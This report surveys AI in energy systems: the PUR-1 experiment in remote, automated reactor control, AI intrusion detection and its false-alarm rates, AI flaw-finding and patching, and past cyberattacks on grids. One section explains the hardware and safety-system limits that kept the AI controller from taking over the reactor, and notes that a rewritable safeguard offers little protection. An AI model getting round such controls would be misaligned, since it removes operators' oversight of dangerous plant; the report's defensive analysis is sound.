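The neural network matches the simulation that trained it much more closely than it matches the reactor. Even within the simulation, its error reached 70 per cent in some places, mainly where there were few neutrons, including near the control rods. The 9.2 per cent error in power was measured over two full cycles of starting up, running at 10 and then 65 per cent power, and shutting down. The team attributes it mainly to imprecise estimates of how strongly each rod affects the reaction, and to errors that accumulate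 from one model to the next. The network is accurate enough to show an operator roughly what a rod movement will do but too coarse to reveal a 3 per cent fault in a power sensor, so fault detection needs a model that corrects itself with each new reading.

Some researchers want the digital twin to make decisions too. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a design for a salt-cooled reactor in which reinforcement learning sets the power and manages pump maintenance. The design, which has run only in simulation, removes the engineer who decides how to respond to alarms in ordinary condition monitoring.

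### The PUR-1 experiment

On 13 July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue announced that they had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of Purdue's PUR-1 reactor. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls this a first for the United States. INL and Idaho State University had demonstrated related digital twin technology in 2023, according to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026). By March 2026, an INL project with Purdue had remotely moved a rod in the reactor and established two-way communication, according to Agarwal's *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (2026).

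The experiment linked high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Measurements from the reactor went to its digital twin. Software calculated how far to move an auxiliary rod, and the laboratory's DeepLynx data platform delivered the instruction through the cloud. The rod moved, the power changed slightly, and the loop repeated with new measurements.

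Such a loop can work over a network because reactors respond more slowly than the speed of fission would suggest. The standard equation for the number of neutrons n, which is proportional to power, is:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) n + Σ λ_i C_i

The reactivity ρ measures how far the chain reaction is from balance, and is zero when power is steady. Λ is the very short average time in which one neutron gives rise to the next. Most neutrons appear at once, but a small fraction β, about 0.75 per cent at PUR-1, comes later from the decay of fission products. The last term adds up these delayed neutrons, where C_i is the amount of each group of fission products and λ_i its decay rate. The average delay ranges from about a third of a second to 75 seconds across the groups. As long as ρ stays below β, the first term is negative and the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so power changes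 over seconds. If ρ rose above β, power could multiply in a small fraction of a second, far too fast for a computer in another state to respond.

The team first used an ordinary digital control loop. The commonest rule for one is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which is among the methods built into the PUR-1 twin:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt

The command u depends on the current gap e between target and measured power, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants K, and the rule involves no machine learning.

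In the second stage, the team added a reinforcement learning model that ran inside software simulating the reactor's physics. At PUR-1, the model helped smooth small fluctuations and hold the reactor steady, with nobody on site moving the control rods by hand. Starting up the reactor, making large power changes and responding to a fault would be harder.

Idaho National Laboratory's announcement reported success but gave no figures for how closely power followed the target, how long commands took to arrive, or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary control loop. Published timings from separate tests of the digital twin give some idea of the time constraint. Encrypting and sending reactor data took about 390 milliseconds on average, leaving about 610 milliseconds of each one-second cycle for everything else. The calculations fitted into that time, but drawing the three-dimensional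 picture of the core for the operator sometimes did not.

The missing comparison matters because ordinary control is hard to outperform. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) compared PID on a computer model of PUR-1 with predictive control, which forecasts the effects of several possible actions and picks the best. One version forecast with short equations fitted to data, and the other with a neural network. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

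| Time between actions | PID | Predictive, fitted equations | Predictive, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.000033 | 0.000108 | 0.000612 |
| 5 seconds | 0.000052 | 0.000120 | 2.090680 |
| 10 seconds | 0.000480 | 0.000144 | 0.001281 |
| 20 seconds | 0.000976 | 0.000637 | 0.000948 |

PID performed best when the controller could act often, while prediction with fitted equations was better when it acted rarely. At the one-second setting, the fitted equations also needed only 18 actions, compared with 177 for PID, which would mean less wear on a real rod. The neural network never performed best, and at one setting its error was more than 10,000 times that of either other method. None of these controllers used reinforcement learning, but *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which it gave better tracking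 than PID with fixed constants. The paper also argues that safety depends on whether the reactor stays within narrow limits throughout each transition between states, so average accuracy is the wrong test of it.

### Why the AI could not take over the reactor

The hardware at PUR-1 limits what a bad command can do. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which passes data in one direction only. Commands from the twin go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller. The rig moves the auxiliary rod, which holds indium foils in a plastic container and changes the reaction slightly by displacing water. The twin cannot move the three main control rods.

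The reactor also kept its own automatic trip, according to *Digital Control System Purdue University* by Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the controls. INL describes its software as working alongside these safety systems, which could override it throughout. The experiment therefore delegated control of one weak rod at level 3, while the reactor's staff and safety systems remained in place.

A Purdue project on semi-autonomous control uses software that checks possible actions before it issues a command. Chatzidakis (2026) describes a program that identifies what the reactor is doing and fixed rules that narrow the list of permitted actions. A neural network then forecasts the result of each remaining action. The software rules out any action forecast to break a safety limit, scores the others and chooses the best. Like eGridGPT's simulation check, this check relies on accurate forecasts, so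 the design still needs protection that does not depend on them.

### From a research reactor to a power station

Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* compares PUR-1's power to that of ten microwave ovens. A large commercial reactor could run about a million. The difference in power affects both the physics and the stakes. PUR-1 makes no steam, drives no turbine and needs no pumps to cool its core, because warm water rises and cooler water takes its place. In one earlier experiment, the water near the surface of its pool warmed by only about 1 °C in five hours.

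Heat is the main problem at a power station, because a change of power alters the temperature of the fuel and water, which alters the reaction. A controller there has to manage pumps, valves and steam pressure together. Success at PUR-1 is no evidence that a learned controller could do this.

The PUR-1 experiment provides evidence that a simulation alone cannot, because the loop had to work with real neutron detectors, a real actuator and real network delays. The Purdue team found, for instance, that the sensor measuring the auxiliary rod's position sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects, and they had to move the sensor. PUR-1 is the only reactor with fully digital controls that the NRC has licensed, so it is one of the few places in the US where anyone could try this. Most US plants still use analogue controls and would need new equipment first.

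In March 2026 Agarwal proposed harder tests of the ACORN controller, in which it would face a drifting sensor, a faulty rod actuator, falsified data, a blocked communication link and an unexpected jump in reactivity. Purdue has also used PUR-1 data to test intrusion-detection software. A controller that handled both steady running and a sudden fault would be a more convincing candidate for larger reactors, though it would still need testing on a reactor that produces enough heat to need substantial cooling.

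### One control room for several reactors

The commercial interest is mostly in microreactors, which produce up to about 20 megawatts of electricity and which developers hope to deliver to remote towns, military bases and data centres. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) sets out the economic argument that a large plant sells enough electricity to pay for a large staff, but small reactors scattered over remote areas do not.

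Staffing a control room can add far more to the cost of electricity from a small reactor than from a large one. If staffing costs 2 million dollars a year and reactors run 90 per cent of the time, it adds about 25 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about 254 dollars at a 1-megawatt microreactor. The second figure is probably more than the electricity is worth in most places. If one control room served ten such microreactors, it would fall to about 25 dollars per megawatt-hour.

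The saving is smaller if every site still needs guards and maintenance workers. It also assumes that the reactors rarely need attention at the same moment. A storm or a failed communication network could affect all ten at once, and the owner would have to employ enough people to handle such an event. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads the Purdue work, has said that PUR-1 could help to measure the savings, so they have yet to be demonstrated.

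Remote operation and autonomy are separate choices, since a person can run a reactor over a network without AI and an on-site AI could run it without a network. Remote microreactors would rely on a continuous exchange of data, as Toshiba (2025) noted after a test of encrypted communication at PUR-1. More autonomy on site would let a reactor keep running when the link fails, but nobody would be watching it. The PUR-1 twin can fill short gaps in the data by estimating the missing readings from its physics model, though the estimates become less certain as the gap lengthens.

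INL surveyed 47 reactor developers, suppliers, universities and other organisations, and Agarwal reports that only 21 per cent considered AI necessary for autonomy. In preliminary results from the same survey, respondents ranked reduced operating costs as the main benefit of automation, ahead of safety. They ranked getting regulators' approval as the main difficulty.

INL researchers have proposed five classes of remote operation, based on how much a distant control room may do. *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026) applies these classes to a small test reactor that INL is building.

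| Class | What the remote centre can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the reactor |
| 2 | Send commands from a short approved list |
| 3 | Control systems that have no safety role |
| 4 | Control systems that are important to safety |
| 5 | Control the systems that plant safety directly relies on |

MARVEL will produce less than 20 kilowatts of electricity and have two operators (Abou-Jaoude, 2026, *MARVEL Overview and Mission*). INL expects a first chain reaction at the end of 2026 and full power in 2028. GE Vernova Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer, wants to use MARVEL to demonstrate remote operation. Oncken and Eggers conclude that only class 2 may be possible, because the designers put all the reactor's systems on one isolated network and the site is unlikely to allow an outside digital connection. An analogue link from a control room elsewhere in INL could still carry a few fixed signals,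 such as a command to lower the reactor's power, but it could not carry software. Class 3 might also have been possible if the designers had planned for remote operation from the beginning.

Other developers are moving quickly. NuCube Energy (2026) announced a project with Argonne National Laboratory to check whether its microreactor could run with remote monitoring and fewer staff. In the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors, the Antares Mark-0 microreactor was the first to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction, by early June 2026 (Patel, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, 2026). Oklo's Groves became the fifth by early August (Patel, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). These results show that the reactor cores work, but not how many staff the reactors will need.

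The department's Genesis Mission funds work on reactor control as well as grid tools. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports a partnership with Microsoft to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork. INL paid for the PUR-1 experiment from its own research programme but presents it as a contribution to the mission. The mission's stated plan for nuclear energy keeps humans in the loop. The department and its partners will have to decide how many people a control room with ten reactors needs, and how quickly one of those people must be able to take over.

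## AI that detects intrusions, finds flaws and guards sites

Monitoring software that detects equipment faults, such as a worn pump bearing, can also help detect intruders. Utilities and plant owners are using AI to detect intrusions, respond to them, find software flaws before attackers do, and watch the physical site. Researchers have published more about detection than about the other three uses, but they have tested it mostly on small installations and recorded data.

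### From a reading to an alarm

Traditional security software looks for signatures, the traces of previously analysed attacks, so it can miss new ones. An anomaly detector needs no signatures because it looks only for departures from normal behaviour. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that this suits industrial sites because a plant repeats the same processes, its measurements rise and fall together, and records of normal operation are easier to collect than records of many different attacks.

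As in condition monitoring, the system predicts each reading, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. For security, engineers train the model on data from a period they believe was free of attacks. They often set the threshold so that only a small share of the training residuals, such as 1 per cent, exceeds it.

With many sensors, the software combines the residuals into one score, which has to reflect how the errors normally move together. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use a standard formula for this:

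e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment and μ is their normal average. The matrix Σ records how much each residual normally varies and how closely it follows the others. Suppose the residuals of two flow meters on one pipe have a correlation of 0.9. If both meters read one standard deviation too high, e is about 0.5. If one reads high and the other low by the same amount, e is 10. Neither reading is unusual by itself, but two meters on one pipe should give similar readings, so a detector can catch a falsified reading that stays within its normal range.

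Detectors can also monitor network traffic, for example by counting the messages between two controllers. They generally work from a copy of the traffic and send no messages of their own. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems, new research shows*, points out that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected messages. A security scan could therefore cause a fault.

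### The Purdue study for the NRC

In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could recognise a cyberattack on Purdue's PUR-1 reactor. Every second they recorded 67 signals from the reactor and its controls and 11 from its computers and network. They staged eight events, which produced 13 abnormal states to compare with the normal one. Some events were false data injections, which alter measurements so that the system reading them has incorrect information about the physical state. Others were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network so that genuine messages arrive late or not at all. One event simulated an equipment malfunction.

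Unlike an anomaly detector, this software learned from labelled examples of attacks as well as from normal operation. The team compared five methods and chose the random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. One forest decided whether the reactor data was normal, another whether someone was flooding the network, and a third whether an abnormal event involved falsified data or something else. Each judged 20 seconds of data at a time. The first forest gave these results:

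| Test | Abnormal windows | Missed | Normal windows | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events of the kinds used in training | 1,252 | 6 | 37,560 | 0 |
| Events the model had not trained on | 1,540 | 361 | 29,952 | 0 |

The model missed nearly a quarter of the unfamiliar abnormal windows. The third forest did much worse on new events, putting all 7,522 windows in the same class and misclassifying 5,981 of them. The software could often detect a problem but could not identify what it was. Operators need to know because they would respond differently to a broken sensor than to a falsified one.

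The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the study had only about 56 hours of normal operating data and less than two hours of abnormal data. A commercial plant runs for months, through changes of season, repairs and refuelling.

Such a model can score well for the wrong reason. The random forest used to detect network flooding at first classified all the new attack data as normal. When Chatzidakis and colleagues examined its decision trees, they found that it was relying on a computer's processor temperature. The computer had been warmer while they recorded normal data than while they recorded attacks, and it was warm again during the new attacks. After they corrected that signal, the forest made no errors. They could find the fault because decision trees can be inspected, and they recommend simple, explainable models at least as a benchmark. They think use in a power plant is many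 years off.

*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the work, reports that combining reactor and network data improved accuracy. But the two kinds of data were hard to synchronise, and some attacks interfered with collecting them. A flooded network may delay the measurements the detector needs.

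### Results from industrial test beds

Shi and colleagues compared five anomaly detectors on recordings from three test beds: a water treatment plant, a water distribution system, and an installation that combines a boiler and turbine with simulated power generation. They set each threshold so that 1 per cent of the normal training data would exceed it. In an extreme case of drift, four of the five detectors flagged between 78 and 80 per cent of readings in later normal data from the treatment plant, while the fifth flagged 1.3 per cent.

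Continually updating the detector's record of what is normal would keep it current, but could also add attack data to it. The treatment plant recording includes a ten-hour attack, long enough for some of it to enter the updated record. Detection was scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack reading above a random normal one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC was 0.751 with no updating and 0.759 with constant updating. It rose to 0.809 when the record was updated only where a separate test suggested that it was out of date. That test used the whole recording, including data a live system would not yet have, so a version that works in real time is still needed.

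A detector that ranks readings well may still not give a usable alarm. On the boiler and turbine test bed, Shi and colleagues set thresholds meant to flag 0.5 per cent of normal readings. One scoring rule caught 72.1 per cent of attack readings but flagged 2.19 per cent of normal ones. Another caught only 38.4 per cent of attack readings and flagged 0.51 per cent of normal ones.

Argonne National Laboratory ran a test closer to nuclear power, on a loop that contains no nuclear fuel but circulates liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactor designs. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) altered data recorded from the loop to imitate 12 kinds of attack at five levels of severity. They ran 243 experiments with four detection methods.

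| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Statistical test for sudden changes in a sensor | 0.785 |
| Neural network that predicts the next reading | 0.636 |
| Search for broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Neural network that compresses and rebuilds the readings | 0.580 |

The statistical test beat both neural networks, but it still rated a normal reading as more suspicious than an attack reading about one time in five. More severe attacks were not consistently easier to detect. The experiment also could not show how the loop's controls would have reacted to false data, because the researchers altered the data only after it had been recorded.

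### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate therefore limits how useful such a system can be. The chance that an alarm is real is:

P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of checks that coincide with an attack, d is the chance of detecting an attack, and f is the false-alarm rate. A detector that makes 10,000 checks a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one attack comes each year, lasts for a single check and has a 99 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, about one alarm in 3,700 is real.

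Those alarms would take an analyst five hours a day at half an hour each, and an analyst who has dismissed thousands in a row may well dismiss the real one. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the ratio, but cutting false alarms tenfold would improve it to about one in 370. The example also assumes a low false-alarm rate. A rate of 2.19 per cent, as on the boiler and turbine test bed, would mean 219 false alarms a day.

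Test-bed results can hide this problem. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that attacks make up 4 to 12 per cent of the test data from the three test beds Shi and colleagues used. If 4 per cent of checks coincided with an attack, about 98 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct, but the same detector would be nearly useless on its own in a plant that faces one attack a year.

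Operators can reduce the number of separate investigations by grouping alarms that probably share a cause. Starting a large pump, for example, might disturb five sensors, and an analyst could investigate all five alarms together. Blakely and colleagues warn that repairs and changed settings can look like attacks, so linking the detector to the maintenance schedule also helps.

A physical check then tests whether the readings are possible. If 100 litres a second flow into a junction, 100 must flow out. If the meters on the two outgoing pipes show 60 and 30, a meter is wrong, someone has changed a reading, or the pipe is leaking. Argonne's PRO-AID software checks balances of mass, momentum and energy in this way across a plant. It can calculate a flow that no meter measures, and it ranks the possible explanations by probability. An attacker has to keep every balance intact to avoid detection,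 which is harder than imitating one sensor. A failed balance does not prove an attack, because a faulty meter also causes one.

Suppose grouping combines every five alarms into one, and a physical check confirms 95 per cent of real attacks but only 2 per cent of false alarms.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Attacks caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 3,650 | 0.99 | 1 in 3,700 |
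| After grouping | 730 | 0.99 | 1 in 740 |
| After grouping and a physical check | 15 | 0.94 | 1 in 17 |

An analyst can investigate 15 false alarms a year properly, but the chance of missing the attack rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. The physical check also removes far fewer false alarms if the same fault, such as a badly calibrated meter, sets off both the check and the detector.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. pv magazine's *solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026) reports that detection inside an inverter's own software is technically workable, but no link carries the warning to grid operators.

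### Responding without causing the outage

If security software disconnects an office laptop because of a false alarm, the user loses perhaps an hour, but disconnecting a controller in a power station or substation can cause the outage that defenders want to prevent. The controller may carry on with its last instructions, but operators can no longer see what it is doing or change it, and other equipment that depends on its signals may stop. Isolating a substation also removes its readings from state estimation, so operators would lose part of their picture of the grid while they suspect an attack.

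Shutting down is safer at a nuclear plant than on the grid, but it is expensive. A false alarm that shut a 1,000-megawatt reactor for two days would cost the owner 2.4 million dollars in lost sales, at 50 dollars per megawatt-hour. Grid operators would also have to replace its power immediately.

Automatic action makes sense only if

qL > (1 − q)C

where q is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the loss that the action would prevent and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm. With the unfiltered alarms in the example, the prevented loss would have to be about 3,700 times the cost of a mistake. After grouping and a physical check, 16 times would be enough. A better detector thus does more than save analysts' time: it widens the range of actions that an owner can reasonably automate.

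*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an older paper about office networks, describes the same dilemma. Acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes rules based on waiting times, which let evidence build up but also give fast malware time to spread.

A reasonable compromise is to automate the actions that are easy to reverse. Software could save records, refuse a new remote log-in or close the link between the business network and the plant while the controllers keep running. That is level 3 on the NRC's scale, for a narrow set of actions. The software would only recommend isolating a controller or shutting down equipment, which is level 2. Even the easily reversed actions need testing, since the plant may depend on data from the business network in undocumented ways.

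The case for automation is stronger for rooftop solar, because no operator could reset thousands of inverters by hand during an attack. In its CIGAR project, Berkeley Lab studied how to reconfigure inverters automatically when someone attacks them remotely. The researchers also examined problems that the protection could cause. A response that changes thousands of inverters at once could disturb the grid's voltage, whether or not the attack was real.

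### Finding flaws before attackers do

AI can also look for weaknesses before anyone breaks in. In one approach, a program unpacks a device's firmware, the software built into it, then identifies the components and looks for code that resembles known flaws. Language models can go further by reading the code, suggesting where it might fail and writing an input to test for the suspected flaw. Engineers run the test on a spare device or a simulated copy.

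False alarms are less of a problem in finding flaws than in detecting intrusions, because an engineer can usually reproduce a real flaw in a laboratory and discard a suggestion that does not work, without touching a running plant. The software can therefore be wrong quite often and still be worth using.

The US Department of Energy has supported this work for several years. Its *Success Story—@DiSCo’s Rhythm Keeps Hackers Offbeat* (2024) describes @DisCo, a machine-learning tool that helps utilities and solar manufacturers find flaws in the firmware of devices such as inverters. In November 2026, Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported that, according to officials, AI was helping to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. Such a model can help set priorities, since a minor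 flaw matters more in a system that many others rely on.

DerGuard, a project led by the Georgia Institute of Technology, focuses on solar panels, batteries and car chargers. It combines security work on single devices with analysis of the whole grid, and Georgia Tech says it is meant to assess, discover and mitigate vulnerabilities automatically. Both levels matter because an attacker could exploit the same flaw in thousands of inverters at once. *Securing the Grid's Edge*, from ITI, a research institute at the University of Illinois, describes what appears to be the same project and puts its budget at $4.2 million. Georgia Tech also has $4.6 million from the department for a separate project, Phorensics, to anticipate attacks and work out afterwards which flaws the attackers used.

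Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) does not report how many flaws the inverter research has found or fixed. In it, Saman Zonouz, who leads DerGuard, warns that AI security tools can give attackers new ways in. He wants a grid that can keep running safely when its AI fails.

Sabin reports that some developers of the most advanced AI models, along with the White House and security organisations, started programmes in autumn 2026 to cut costs and provide resources for operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these operators are short of security staff and money. Free tools would help them find more flaws, but people would still have to install the fixes.

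### The patching gap

Fixing a flaw in operational technology (OT) takes much longer than finding it, because the manufacturer has to write a patch and the utility has to test it and wait for a planned outage. Older devices may never get a patch because the manufacturer no longer supports them. Suppose a utility can install 80 patches a year during its maintenance outages. If AI raises the number of relevant flaws found each year from 60 to 200, the utility can no longer keep up and falls behind by 120 a year.

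Attackers can also use AI, which leaves utilities less time to fix flaws. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by the equipment supplier Siemens Energy, states that AI needs 15 minutes to exploit a flaw and a utility needs months to recover. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in the subject, and recovering from an attack is a different task from installing a patch. But if the 15-minute figure is typical, even a utility that patches within weeks would be far too slow.

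A run of outages in November 2026 illustrated the risk of hurrying. The Associated Press described them in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures on 16 and 17 November. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

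AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, which he blamed for the NSA's outage. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. In the same month, the security company Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, and US authorities urged organisations to install the update.

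Utilities face the same choice between leaving a known flaw open and risking a bad patch, although none of the outages that Grantham-Philips and colleagues list was at a power company. Utilities can reduce both risks by first fixing the flaws that an attacker could reach. For the rest, they can block the network path to the device until the next planned outage. AI may eventually speed up the repairs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is currently better at exploiting flaws than at writing patches.

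### Cameras, drones and insiders

Substations and power plants also need protection from physical intruders. Motion sensors at these sites react to wind and animals as well as intruders. A vision model can classify what appears on camera as people, vehicles or animals and show a guard the relevant clips. The guard can dismiss a false alarm caused by a fox in seconds, whereas a false cyber alarm might take an analyst half an hour. A guard can therefore tolerate ten false alarms a day, a number that would exhaust an analyst.

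Missed intruders are the greater worry. A model trained mostly on clear daytime pictures may fail in fog or snow, so a site should keep fence sensors that do not depend on the cameras. The guard remains responsible for the response, which puts these systems at level 1 or 2.

Drone detection systems combine radar, radio receivers and cameras with software designed to distinguish drones from birds by their shape and movement. The software also has to recognise the utility's own drones, which inspect power lines. Many countries restrict who may jam drones or shoot them down, so a site that detects one may be able to do little more than record the flight, move staff under cover and call the police.

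Monitoring employees is harder. Insider-threat software looks for unusual patterns in door records, log-ins and file downloads. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of a plant's 1,000 workers each month. That makes 60 false flags a year, at a plant that may go decades without a case of sabotage, so almost everyone it flags will be innocent. Checking a flag means investigating a colleague who may only have worked odd hours during a refuelling outage. If workers come to feel under suspicion, they may become less willing to report their own mistakes, and a nuclear plant depends on those reports. Requiring two people to be present for sensitive work gives some protection without anyone having to predict who is dangerous.

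## Recorded attacks on energy systems, and what AI adds for attackers

Hackers have caused blackouts only a few times, and in the best-documented cases engineers restored power by hand within hours. Gunfire and arson have caused longer blackouts. Attackers have begun to use AI against industrial equipment, mostly in the early stages of an attack, to find targets and write software to use against them.

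### Who attacks energy systems

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defends the country against hostile states, criminals seeking money, politically motivated "hacktivists" and insiders, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Terrorists also threaten the energy sector, though they have mostly used physical force.

| Attacker | Usual aim | Usual means | Record against energy |
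|---|---|---|---|
| States | Weaken or warn an opponent, prepare for war | Long, well-funded intrusions; hired saboteurs | Blackouts in Ukraine, a largely failed attack in Poland |
| Criminals | Money | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | A US fuel pipeline closed in 2021 |
| Terrorists and extremists | Spread fear or force political change | Gunfire, arson, explosives | Local blackouts, several foiled plots |
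| Hacktivists | Publicity | Break-ins at poorly protected sites | Mostly brief disruption |
| Insiders | Grievance, money or ideology | Access they already have | Rare, but expensive |

States account for three-quarters of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure, according to a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Some state-aligned groups are also studying how plants work. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* cites the security company Dragos, which found that several of these groups were collecting configuration and alarm files from industrial sites in 2025. An intruder who understands such files can choose a particular physical effect instead of switching off whatever is within reach.

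Criminals can stop an energy supply without touching its controls. In May 2021 a gang locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for about five days.

These groups are often hard to tell apart. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly on Russia-linked sabotage and other covert attacks in Europe. Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Local criminals and people recruited online now carry out most of them, which lets Moscow deny involvement. Russia rejects the accusation. A man who sets fire to a cable may therefore be a career criminal whom a state has paid and whom the police suspect of terrorism.

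### Attacks on grids and industrial plants

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US government alert. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled equipment that passes commands to substations, so the companies could not simply go back to remote control. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power in one to six hours.

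A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's demand for roughly an hour. This time, software sent the switching commands that people had sent in 2015. Engineers again restored supply by hand. Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, so that reconnecting the power might damage equipment. This failed, but it targeted the manual recovery that had worked the year before. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both attacks.

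The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted the safety system, which shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous, much as a reactor's protection system does. The attackers' software caused faults that triggered two automatic shutdowns, according to a US indictment made public in 2022 that charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. If the attackers had disabled the safety system without triggering it, the plant would have kept running without one of its last automatic safeguards. Similarly, a program meant to block an AI's dangerous commands offers little protection if an intruder can rewrite it.

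The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against numerous wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that heats nearly half a million customers' buildings. The attackers damaged equipment at the farms, so grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. The attack on the heating plant did not interrupt its supply. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write part of the file-destroying software found at the manufacturer.

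In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant the previous December, through a network route its investigators had never seen before. If the campaign had worked, 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). In July 2026 the UK and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB*, 2026). A government attribution carries more diplomatic weight than a company's, but governments rarely publish all their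 evidence.

That same month, a cyberattack stopped a British power plant for four days. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in the *Telegraph* for the link to Iran. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but, as of late August, had not formally blamed anyone. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind a wave of attacks on US water systems. The link to Iran rests on press reports and one expert's tentative judgement.

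Officials have not explained how the attack worked, so it is unclear whether the hackers stopped the generator or its owner shut it down as a precaution. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. The *Financial Times* described the site as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high. If a peaker produces 20 megawatts and the grid keeps enough reserve to lose 1,800, attackers would have to stop 90 such plants at once to use up the reserve. Attacking many small sites together is now plausible, however, since the attackers in Poland reached about 30 wind and solar farms in one day.

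| Attack | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers, up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | A fifth of the city's demand, about an hour | Manual restoration; attack on relays failed |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two plant shutdowns | Safety system shut the plant down |
| Poland, 2025 | Remote control lost at about 30 sites, no blackout | Farms kept running without it |
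| UK, 2026 | One small generator, four days | Plant too small to matter to the grid |

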